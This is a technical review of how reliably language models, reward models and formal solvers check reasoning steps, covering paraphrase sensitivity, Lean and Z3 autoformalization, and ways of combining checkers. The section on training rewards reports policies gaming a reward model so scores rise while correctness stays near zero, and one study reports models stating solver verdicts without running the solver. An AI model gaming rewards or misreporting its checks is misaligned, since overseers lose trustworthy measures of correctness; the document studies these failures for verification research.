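For hard cases, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) instructs human annotators to treat two claims as different in meaning if some possible evidence would support one but not the other. For a deductive step, an annotator can look for a situation in which one version's premises or conclusion would be true and the other's false.

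*LGMT* (2026), a tool for testing logical reasoning, starts from formulas instead. It rewrites a formula, for example by adding a double negation, and uses the solver Z3 to guarantee that the new version is equivalent. In one case, a model correctly answered "true" to the original problem but "false" after a double-negation rewrite. However, the new formula must still be translated into English, and according to the tool's documentation, a language model may change the meaning if it translates the whole problem again.

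The wording of the checking question needs the same care. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one question reversed the meaning of the answers, which made models' consistent answers look contradictory.

The reverse test has a different weakness, because planted errors can have a recognisable style. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied logs from an AI agent playing a text-based game, in which another system had caused an error at one step. They trained a simple word-counting program to find the faulty step using only the text of each step, without the task or earlier steps. It found the right one in all 311 logs. After a language model had paraphrased the faulty steps, the program still found 273 of 285. A checker could therefore do well on such data without following the reasoning. Changing a single word or number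 by hand, as in the ticket example, leaves fewer clues.

### Rewording the text that a model checks

Published tests of rewording mostly cover tasks other than checking deductive steps, and several found only small effects. In Xu and Gao's experiment, rewording the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy at finding it by +1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by +0.4, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Human reviewers checked 60 of the paraphrases and judged 56 equivalent to the original and 4 slightly different. These are changes in average accuracy, so individual verdicts could have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

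Style also explained little of the misgrading in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models grade real students' solutions. The researchers took 72 solutions that a model had misgraded by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The model still misgraded 88.9% of the rewritten solutions by at least two points. The sample contained only misgraded solutions, so the test doesn't measure how often rewriting would make a correct grade wrong.

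A proof's brevity can affect the verdict more than its style does. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model grader took marks off for skipped steps even when the course allowed students to skip them. A terse proof is therefore more likely to be wrongly rejected, although a strict grader could reply that it does contain less of the argument.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on two process reward models. They used GPT-4o to change solutions from ProcessBench in several ways. The table shows the average change in the models' scores, which range from 0 to 1.

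| Change to the solution or question | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Invented assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Rewording hardly affected either model, but Skywork also gave fairly high scores to many solutions whose scores should have dropped. The researchers take this as a sign that such models detect fluent writing more than sound logic. The evidence for Skywork's failure is weaker than it looks, because an invented assumption can be harmless if no later step uses it. The models' stability under rewording may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers inspected a pair by hand only if the score had changed by more than 0.5, and discarded it if they found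 a fault. This would remove faulty paraphrases that changed the score a lot and leave in the ones that didn't change it.

Text with no content can also raise the rate at which some checkers accept an answer, as Gupta and Joshi report.

Wording also affects human reviewers. Park and colleagues gave 800 people explanations of moral judgements in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. The odds that a reader reported an error were about 39% lower with the confident tone than with the neutral one. Developers should therefore remove phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt" before sending disputed steps to people.

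### Rewording the question put to the checker

Rewording the instruction in a prompt can change the verdict on an unchanged step. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models with pairs of questions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" After they subtracted each model's disagreement with itself, rewording the question lowered agreement on true-or-false judgements by an average of 5.7 points. The drop ranged from about 1 point for Gemma 4 31B to 14 points for Magistral Small.

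The average loss was 18.1 points when models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Coherence still showed the largest effect after the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, so the longer scale doesn't fully explain the loss. A developer should probably still ask for a verdict on one clear question instead of a general quality score. The study assumes that the paired questions are equivalent, which no independent reviewer confirmed, and it doesn't show whether the flips made the models more or less accurate.

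An instruction to be more critical changes the task, so its effects can be larger. Zhou and colleagues compared a basic prompt with a more critical one written for each benchmark. The arrows show the change from the basic prompt to the critical one.

| Checker and problems | Correct solutions rejected | First error missed or misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 4% → 23% | 82% → 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 17% → 15% | 42% → 33% |
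| Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, Hard2Verify | 6% → 21% | 87% → 82% |

The critical prompt improved both rates for Qwen3-8B on MATH. In the other two cases it caught a few more errors but rejected many more correct solutions. The prompts also transferred poorly between benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tuned on one kind of problem will work on another.

### A leaning before the written check

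Zhou and colleagues found that a checker's explanation often seems to justify a verdict the model was already likely to give. Checkers usually write the explanation before the verdict, which should make them less dependent on first impressions. In one case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and Qwen3-8B repeated the mistake in its check and accepted the step. It also rejected a correct calculation of a 4-by-5 rectangle's area because the solution hadn't made clear which side was the length. Which side is called the length doesn't affect the area, so the model had treated a matter of style as an error.

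The researchers suspected that the model was leaning towards acceptance or rejection before it wrote about a step. Qwen3-8B normally checks each step in its own paragraph, so they looked at its internal activations at the paragraph break just before each check. Their experiment had four stages:

1. They ran the checker 16 times on each of a set of flawed solutions and kept those where it found the error in some runs and passed the whole solution in others.
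2. They recorded the activations at the break before the check of the faulty step.
3. They subtracted the average for runs that had accepted the step from the average for runs that had rejected it. The result is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to greater strictness.
4. They added this direction at every paragraph break while the model checked new solutions.

At the best setting tested, adding the strict direction made the model pass a third fewer flawed solutions. A similar direction for leniency reduced the number of correct solutions it rejected by 56.5%. The explanations changed along with the verdicts. With the strict direction added, the model calculated that −16 + 100 − 25 is 59 and rejected the bandage problem's x + 44.

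The activations before the check clearly influence the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show that the verdict is fixed by then. An early tendency toward one verdict also may not come from the solution's style, since the model has already read the solution and may have noticed a real error. A developer still has reason to compare the verdicts on several wordings rather than treat a detailed explanation as proof of a careful check.

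### Paraphrases and the formalizer

A solver receives only formulas, so rewording a step can't affect its verdict unless the formulas change. They may change, because the formalizer works from the English sentence and a paraphrase can alter what it writes. Programs that follow fixed rules can also be sensitive to how something is written. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of programs that compare a model's final answer with an answer key. Depending on the programs' settings, they rejected between 5% and 46% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently.

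In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) measured how often two models' Lean translations of university exercises compiled. With one attempt per exercise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 37% on the original wording to 45–47% on paraphrases, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 10% to 7%. The paraphrases came from a model that had read the correct formal statement, so they may have been more explicit than the originals. Moore and Shah checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning only with a numerical similarity score, which can miss a small logical change.

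Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, paraphrased with fixed rules instead, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They report that the translations before and after a paraphrase were equivalent in 19–56% of cases. That range can't be right under their own definition, which counts a pair as equivalent only if both translations compile, because both compiled in 7–21% of pairs for the four OpenAI models they tested.

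In most pairs neither translation compiled, so the wording made no difference. In 3–11% of all pairs, depending on the model and the problems, only one translation compiled. Among pairs where at least one compiled, that share was 16–61%. The OpenAI models gave identical output when the researchers repeated a prompt, so these differences came from the wording. When both translations compiled, they were usually almost identical.

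Many of the failures were trivial. When "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple" was reworded as "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", the model o1 wrote `SimpleGroup` instead of Lean's `IsSimpleGroup`, and the code no longer compiled. In a step checker, this would change the verdict from proved or refuted to undecided. A repair loop would probably fix the name, but it might also correct a mistake in the step being checked.

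A paraphrase can also change whether the statement is true. One exercise concerns the numbers 0 to n − 1, with multiplication that keeps only the remainder after division by n. It asks for a proof that they don't form a group, a structure in which, among other things, every element has an inverse. The only change was from "Prove that" to "We show that", and o3 wrote two different theorems:

- **"Prove that":** there is no way to make these numbers a group.
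- **"We show that":** some number a has no b for which ab = 1.

Feng, Lou and Sharma treat the "Prove that" version as correct and the "We show that" version as too weak. But the "Prove that" version is false, because the numbers form a group under addition and the Lean statement doesn't specify multiplication. The "We show that" version is true, since 0 has no multiplicative inverse. A formal checker could therefore prove or refute the same correct claim depending on whether it begins with "We show that" or "Prove that", even though the mathematics is the same.

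Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested seven models on translating whole proofs into Lean. They counted a translation as correct if Lean accepted it and a language model judged it faithful. On competition problems, paraphrasing raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's rate of correct translations from 1.2% to as much as 12.7%. It lowered the rate for ProofBridge, a specialised formalizer, from 21.3% to 17.6%. ProofBridge did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but worse on all four paraphrases. Part of this variation is chance, because each model made only one attempt per proof. When the researchers took eight outputs per proof, the effect of style was small but consistent.

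They also ran the reverse test, changing one number or symbol in a proof and checking whether the translation kept the change. The results were much worse. Among outputs that clearly showed either the original or the changed version, five of the models kept the change in an average of only 6.3% of cases. ProofBridge kept it in 41.8%, and ProofFlow, another specialised system, in 26.1%. When the researchers changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²" in one proof, ProofBridge still wrote 4 = 2². When they deleted the justification for a step, the models usually supplied a new one.

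A formalizer like this could pass the wording test because it makes so little use of the text. If it writes the expected proof regardless of what the text says, neither a paraphrase nor a mistake will change its output. The problem may be less severe for a formalizer given only one step and its premises, since it has less context from which to guess the original. Four of the seven models were also trained to find proofs rather than translate them, and the prompts asked for code that compiles.

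### Vague steps must become exact

A step written in ordinary language can be ambiguous, so formalizing it requires choosing one meaning. For example, the step "Ana and Ben paid 12 dollars for the gift, so it cost 24 dollars" is valid if each of them paid 12 dollars, but wrong if they paid 12 dollars between them. The formalizer can write 12 + 12 = 24 or 12 = 24, and that choice determines whether the solver accepts the step.

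Compressed steps cause a similar problem. "x² = 9, so x = 3" is valid if x is the length of a fence but not if x can be negative. If the step doesn't specify, the formalization must either add x > 0 or leave it out. The earlier steps may show whether x is positive, if premise selection has kept the relevant ones. Otherwise, adding the condition could hide a real error, and leaving it out could cause a correct step to be rejected.

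The prompt can make a checker more likely to read a step favourably. In their Lean prompt, Moore and Shah told the model to make reasonable assumptions if a statement was underspecified. A step checker given that instruction may treat whatever assumption makes the step work as reasonable.

Running the formalizer several times can reveal some of these choices. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that one sentence can have several distinct translations, and that a system may produce different ones on different runs. If the translations differ only in names or layout, the verdict should stay the same, although a prover with limited time may prove one version and fail on another. If one translation is provable and another refutable, the step is probably ambiguous. The system can then report both readings or prompt the generator to specify whether Ana and Ben paid 12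 dollars each or together. If the formalizer produces the same reading every time, repetition won't expose the ambiguity, but paraphrasing the step might.

### When the verdict is a training reward

Errors that depend on wording do more harm when developers use the verdicts to train the generator. Reinforcement learning makes the model being trained, called the *policy*, more likely to produce whatever earns a reward.

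Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever their wording. A correct answer then earns 0.65 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. This gap equals 1 − α − β, where α is the false-accept rate and β the false-reject rate. As long as the gap is positive, correct answers still earn more on average, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they describe, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

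Suppose that the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers written in a plain style and 60% of those written in a textbook style. If the policy uses the textbook style a tenth of the time before training, a test at that point would measure a false-accept rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. During training, the policy can earn four times as much reward on problems it can't solve by always using the textbook style, which raises the false-accept rate to 60%.

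How much a policy exploits a checker's error depends on whether it ever produces the rewarded wording and how reliably the checker rewards it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly rewarded any answer that contained a particular word. The policy ended up with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

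Tiwari and colleagues observed the effect with a real process reward model. They trained a small Qwen model on problems from AIME 2024, using only the scores from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter reward model. The average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never went above about 4%. The researchers then had the trained model solve problems from AIME 2025 and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics:

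| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% isn't good evidence of better reasoning either, because so few answers were correct. The experiment covers one small reward model and one policy. It also lacks reworded solutions from before training, which would show how much rewording lowers the score by itself. That effect probably explains little of the 43%, since the score from Skywork's larger model dropped by only 0.02 when the researchers reworded ordinary solutions.

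Qwen's reward model changed its scores less than the other model did when the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, but the policy trained on those scores still reached the maximum within 100 training steps while its accuracy fell to zero. A wording test on ordinary text can't show that a checker is safe to use as a reward. The developer has to repeat the test on the policy's own answers during training and compare the scores with an independent measure of correctness. This applies to formal checkers too, because a policy could learn to write wrong steps in ways that lead the formalizer to correct them.

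## Choosing a checker for each step and combining verdicts

A language model can check any reasoning step but often accepts wrong ones. A formal checker accepts wrong steps less often but leaves many steps undecided. A developer who has both must decide which verdict to trust on each step, and the best evidence for that choice comes from studies that ran both on the same reasoning.

### A model and an exact checker on the same puzzles

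Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a short program can check exactly:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network, using a fixed number of colours, so that no two linked points match.
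- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same planning problems with misleading names, such as "succumb" for putting down a block.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged in a separate query whether it was correct. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it received all its earlier attempts and criticisms and tried again, until it accepted a solution or reached 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the checker with an exact program and varied how much feedback it gave. In the last variant, GPT-4 received no feedback and made fresh attempts until the program accepted one. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved in each domain.

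| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program reports every error | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
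| Up to 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four domains because of GPT-4's error rates as a checker. The paper uses "false positive" for a wrong solution that GPT-4 accepted, so its false-positive rate is a false-accept rate.

| Problems | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
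| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

(The paper also gives an accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld, but these counts imply 82.4%.)

GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, so its low false-accept rates there don't show that it could tell correct answers from wrong ones. It accepted 6.5% of the wrong colourings and 4.2% of the correct ones. In the loop, each false reject made GPT-4 replace a correct answer, often with a worse one.

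GPT-4's criticisms were also unreliable. In graph colouring, they often cited links that did not exist. When GPT-4 checked expressions that equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some after getting the arithmetic right.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback mattered little and that most of the gain came from many guesses and a sound checker. This fits three of the domains, where the differences between kinds of feedback are small enough to be due to chance. Blocksworld is an exception, because reporting the first error there raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh attempts.

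Later models did much better with a better prompt. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the rules of Blocksworld and told it to check its plan one action at a time, listing what each action requires, checking whether those conditions held, and writing down the new state. Self-checking raised the success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when five checks of each plan were combined by voting. With an exact checker in the same loop, the success rate was 91.5%.

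Most of the gain from self-checking came from the instructions in the prompt. On a harder set with up to seven blocks, Gemini solved about 56% of problems at the first attempt. Self-checking with the full instructions raised this to 79.5%, but a prompt that omitted both the rules and the step-by-step instructions reached only 57.5%. Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong solutions that Gemini accepted, whereas GPT-4 had mainly rejected correct ones in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld.

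Self-checking also helped less when the problems were in ordinary English. Compared with simpler prompts, it raised Gemini's success rate from 39.2% to 65.0% on problems in a formal planning language, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% on problems in English.

### From puzzles to ordinary reasoning

Stechly and colleagues defend their choice of puzzles by arguing that any reasoning task must draw on the same abilities, or else it tests only recall. This is plausible for steps that apply a rule or track a changing situation. But a puzzle comes with a complete set of rules, so nobody has to supply a missing premise or decide what a word means. The program also reads the solution directly, without a language model translating it. The puzzles therefore show what an exact checker can add when translation is perfect, which is more than it can add in ordinary reasoning.

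Chen, Cao and Pan (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, compared the two kinds of checker on steps that needed translation. Their system, SWRV, splits a small Llama model's answers to logic questions into statements and the evidence for each. Then either a language model or the solver Z3 checks whether the evidence supports each statement. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of correct items a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

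| Checker | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.067 |
| Z3, with translations by o3-mini-high | 0.078 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.124 |

The o3-mini-high model did better when it judged the steps itself than when it translated them for Z3. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the results as a success for Z3, which beat the small Llama model. The solver pipeline succeeded on only about 72% of cases, and SWRV marks a step as correct when its checker reaches no conclusion. All three scores are very low, partly because they also count mistakes in splitting up the answer. For the same reason, they can't be converted into false-accept or false-reject rates.

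In one of their examples, a solver reaches the right verdict by accident. The step being checked was that two recruits, F and G, could not be in the same branch of the army, so F must be an engineer. The translation left out the evidence about F and G, so Z3 checked only whether F must be an engineer given no premises. Z3 rejected the step without testing the actual argument, which is wrong because knowing that two people are in different branches doesn't show which branch either is in.

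*Know Your Limits* compares the methods in more detail, on 610 inferences from confidentiality agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used in three ways: judging the inferences directly, translating them into formulas and reasoning over the formulas itself, or translating them and running Z3 on the formulas. The error columns give shares of all the inferences, so they are lower than the false-accept and false-reject rates.

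| Who decides | Unsupported claim accepted | Supported claim called unsupported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from the text | 20.3% | 2.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude, from the formulas | 8.9% | 6.5% | 83.0% |
| Z3, from the formulas | 3.9% | 5.4% | 74.5% |

For all five models in the study, Z3 accepted fewer unsupported claims than the model did when reading the text, but it also missed more supported ones. Z3's lower accuracy with Claude's formulas probably comes from missing verdicts. Its accuracy was 74.5%, but the wrong classifications listed for it cover only 12% of the inferences. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from cases where Claude's code did not run properly, which the researchers name as a main type of failure. A lenient answer key is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had relabelled the inferences by strict logical standards.

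Claude is not a substitute for the solver, even though it scored better with the formulas. The models were prompted to classify by running the solver, but they often reported a classification without doing the formal reasoning. A developer who wants a formal verdict has to run the solver and read its output directly.

### A decision procedure

These results suggest dividing the work by what each step needs:

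1. **Decide whether the step has a stable formal meaning.** Arithmetic, algebra, dates and explicit rules usually do. Words such as "reasonable" and "likely" usually don't.
2. **Split mixed steps.** "The repair took 40 days, which is unreasonable, so the customer may cancel" contains a judgement about 40 days and the application of a rule. A model or a person can assess the judgement, and a solver can check whether the right to cancel follows from it.
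3. **Translate the formal part and test the translation.** At a minimum, test whether the premises contradict one another and compare the formula with the original sentence. If the translation fails, treat the step as undecided.
4. **Run the formal checker.** Accept a proved step. If the checker refutes a step, look at the counterexample before rejecting it, because the translation may lack a premise.
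5. **Use a model checker for background knowledge and interpretation,** including any premise that the formalizer added.
6. **Send disagreements and undecided steps to a second method or a person.**

Even a proved step depends on the translation test in the third stage. *Magenta* (2026) describes the guarantee of its Lean proof-writing system as "soft" because a model, not Lean, judges whether the formal statement matches the question.

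The generator can make the first stage easier by writing claims that a program can check. *SymStep* (2026) does this for logical reasoning and gives every claim one deterministic check. The approach suits seating puzzles better than medical opinions, which are harder to write as claims a program can check.

The system should record which checker decided each step. "Proved from these premises" and "three models found this plausible" are very different assurances, and readers couldn't tell them apart if both were labeled "verified."

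### How VERGE routes claims

Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, automate much of this procedure. Their system works on whole answers:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own and assigns each to one of six types.
2. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to Z3. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a panel of model judges.
3. For each claim bound for Z3, the model writes three formulas. Z3 tests which of them are equivalent, and the system accepts a translation if at least two agree.
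4. Z3 labels the claim as entailed by the context, contradicted by it, or merely possible.
5. If the code contains an error or Z3 runs out of time, the panel judges the claim instead.
6. The system combines the verdicts into a score. If the score is too low, the generator receives feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds in the main tests.

Suppose the claim is that a payment arrived "more than 30 days" after the invoice. The model might write three candidates: days > 30, ¬(days ≤ 30) and days ≥ 30. The first two are equivalent. The third differs only when the payment arrives at exactly 30 days, so the system would keep the reading shared by the first two. According to the paper's formulas, one model writes all three candidates, so comparing them removes random slips but not a misreading that the model repeats.

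Singh and colleagues tested the router on 54 claims they wrote or collected, and it routed 94% correctly. Some claims were designed to mislead a classifier that relies on keywords. For example, "The score was 110 points" should go to Z3, but "The team gave 110% effort" should not. The router sent 1 of 32 informal claims to Z3, and the published scores imply that it sent 2 of 22 formal claims to the judges. With so few claims, its true error rates could be several times higher.

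The next table shows final-answer accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B for the full system, a version that sent every claim to Z3, and a version that used only model judges.

| Questions | Full system | Everything to Z3 | Judges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 84.7% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| ProofWriter (invented rules) | 89.9% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 91.0% | 90.9% | 70.2% |
| AR-LSAT (law-school admission test) | 91.7% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
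| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 58.9% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.5% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

Routing made almost no difference on logic grids, where nearly every claim is formal, but doubled accuracy on the expert questions. The solver helped most on grids and invented rules. These figures include the effect of retries and don't directly measure how many wrong claims each version accepted.

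Feedback mattered more here than in most of the earlier puzzles. When claims conflict, *VERGE* searches for a small group of them whose removal would make the rest consistent, and has the generator revise that group. Average accuracy over the six sets was 74.5% with this feedback and 63.0% with only minimal feedback from the solver.

The scoring rule is a weak point for anyone who wants valid steps. An entailed claim scores 1, a claim the judges support scores 0.9, and a merely possible claim scores 0.7. If m is the average and s the standard deviation, the answer's score is

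m × max(0.5, 1 − s / (m + 0.01)).

To pass, an answer needs a score of at least 0.75, and its claims must be consistent with one another. Suppose Z3 proves seven of ten claims and finds the other three only possible. Then m = 0.91, s ≈ 0.137, and the score is about 0.77, so the answer can pass even though three of its claims don't follow from the context. A system that must certify every step should use the separate verdicts instead of an average.

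### When the checkers disagree

A formal result can be used to veto a model's verdict. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested this on a related task, in which a model judged whether 1,487 Lean statements were faithful to the original mathematics. The model alone was right 84.5% of the time. Giving it formal evidence, such as a proof that a statement is false, left its accuracy almost unchanged at 84.0%. Using the evidence as a veto changed only seven verdicts and improved five of them. The other two changes may also have been improvements, because the answer key calls those statements faithful even though they are false for n = 0.

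The veto had so little effect because the judge had already flagged 40 of the 47 statements that the formal evidence ruled out. But the formal evidence was usually right when it ruled a statement out. On 143 statements from graduate-level mathematics, 40 of the judge's 78 flags were correct, compared with 7 of the 8 based on formal evidence. A formal flag therefore deserves more weight than a model's, but the absence of one is little evidence that a statement is correct.

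*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) found that mechanical checks of Lean translations caught mistakes that every model judge in its experiments had missed. The checks test a statement on specific numbers and look for statements that are true only for trivial reasons. But they raise false alarms about legitimate definitions and can miss a statement that covers fewer cases than the original, so the system requires a person to approve the result at certain points.

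*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy for a model checker that gives scores uses two cut-offs. For example, the system might accept steps that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and send the rest to a more expensive check. This saves money only if most scores are near 0 or 1. It is safe only if the scores are accurate, so that about 95% of steps that score 0.95 are correct, because the model checker's confident mistakes never reach the expensive check.

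People don't always agree either. The two annotators in *Know Your Limits* gave the same label to 81% of the contract inferences. Most of their disagreements were about whether the text supported a claim or left it open, which is also where models and solvers disagree most. A logician settled those cases. Reviewers need a written rule about which background assumptions to allow, or their verdicts will be inconsistent too.

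### One thousand steps

A worked example shows how these choices affect the number of errors that survive. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 steps, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The rates are invented, but each is plausible given the measurements so far:

- The model checker accepts 30% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones.
- The formal checker reaches a verdict on 70% of steps, or 630 correct and 70 wrong. The share it proves (63%) is within the range that Hu and colleagues found.
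- Silent correction makes the formal checker prove 10% of the wrong steps it decides, even after the translation test. That is 7 steps, and it refutes the other 63.
- Bad translations make it refute 10 of the 630 correct steps it decides. It proves the other 620.

The model alone accepts 30 wrong steps and rejects 90 correct ones. If undecided steps are rejected, the formal checker alone accepts only 7 wrong steps but rejects 280 correct ones, including 10 that it refutes and 270 that it can't decide.

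The mixture uses the formal verdict where there is one and sends the 300 undecided steps to the model. The model accepts 9 of the 30 wrong steps and rejects 27 of the 270 correct ones. Including the formal checker's errors, the mixture accepts 7 + 9 = 16 wrong steps and rejects 10 + 27 = 37 correct ones.

A developer could also run the model on the 700 steps with a formal verdict and have a person settle the disagreements. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent and the person is always right, this takes about 95 reviews, removes 5 more wrong steps, and restores 9 correct ones that had been wrongly rejected.

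Now suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong steps come from a misreading of the question that the generator, the model checker and the formalizer all share. The model checker accepts all 10. The formal checker decides 7 of them and proves all 7, because the formalizer has written the misreading into the premises. The results for the other 90 are the same as before.

| Arrangement | Wrong steps accepted | The same, with a shared misreading | Correct steps rejected | Correct ten-step chains that pass |
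|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 30 | 37 | 90 | 35% |
| Formal only, undecided rejected | 7 | 13 | 280 | 2% |
| Mixture | 16 | 24 | 37 | 66% |
| Mixture, person settles disagreements | 11 | 20 | 28 | 73% |

(The last column assumes that verdicts on different steps are independent.)

The mixture accepts about half as many wrong steps as the model alone and also rejects fewer correct ones. The formal checker alone is the safest, but it would reject almost every correct chain of ten steps. Using it alone makes sense only where a false accept is very harmful and the generator can keep producing new attempts, or where most steps are simple enough to bring coverage close to 100%.

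The shared misreading nearly doubles the number of errors that the two safest arrangements miss. Human review of disagreements doesn't catch the added errors, because the checkers agree on those steps. If the person also reviewed all 300 undecided steps, 2 wrong steps would remain without the shared misreading, and 9 would remain with it. Seven of those 9 are steps that the formal checker proved and the model accepted.

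The example also shows that no fixed rule for disagreements is safe, because the better default depends on how common errors are and how often each checker rejects correct steps. Gupta and Joshi report that when model checkers disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong, which would favour rejecting it. But in the example without a shared misreading, 62 of the 67 proved steps that the model rejects are correct.

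### What the extra checks cost

More checks mean more model calls and longer waits. Bohnet and colleagues used about 6 calls per Blocksworld problem with single checks and 14 with five votes per check, and the extra votes raised accuracy from about 80% to 85%. *VERGE* takes 15 to 30 seconds per round for answers with more than 20 claims, compared with about two seconds for an ordinary answer. In the worked example, the mixture needs 1,000 translations, the proof searches and 300 model checks. Adding the human reviews requires running the model on all 1,000 steps, so removing each of the 5 extra errors takes about 140 more model checks and 19 human reviews, though the same work also keeps 9 correct steps from being rejected.

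Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied cascades, a common way to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question, a checker reads each answer, and an expensive model replaces the answers that the checker rejects. They tested Qwen2.5 models of various sizes on mathematics problems, with OpenAI models as checkers. The checkers judged whole solutions without seeing the answer key.

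When GPT-4o-mini checked Qwen models' answers to school word problems, its false-accept rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for one with 14 billion parameters. This matches what Zhou, Xu and colleagues found about stronger generators. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 lowered the false-accept rate from 42% to about 5%, but GPT-4.1 sent 46% of answers to the expensive model.

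Rajput and colleagues conclude that a low false-accept rate loses the savings the cascade was built for. But most of that loss comes from the cheap model's errors. It was wrong on 39% of these problems, so even a perfect checker would have sent 39% of its answers on for replacement. Judging by their figures, GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the correct answers, which added about 9 unnecessary replacements per 100 questions.

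They also trained the cheap model on the expensive model's corrections, hoping it would need fewer, but it got worse. Over the rounds of training, the share of wrong answers reaching users varied between 14% and 32%, while the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, so the exact course may not repeat, but the gap between the actual and estimated rates is large. The checker can't count the errors it misses, so a developer who monitors quality through the checker won't see them.

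The study tested remedies in a simulation of a simple classification task, not on language models. The simulated checker accepted everything in one region of the inputs. Without a remedy, the final error rate was 25%. Using four checkers lowered it to 14% but required four times as much checking. Checking a random 40% of items against the true answers, and training the generator on the errors found, lowered it only to 22%. Four real language models would probably help less than the four simulated checkers did, because their blind spots aren't independent, as the simulated ones were. The simulation also used audits to improve the generator, whereas a developer mainly needs them to measure how many errors get through.

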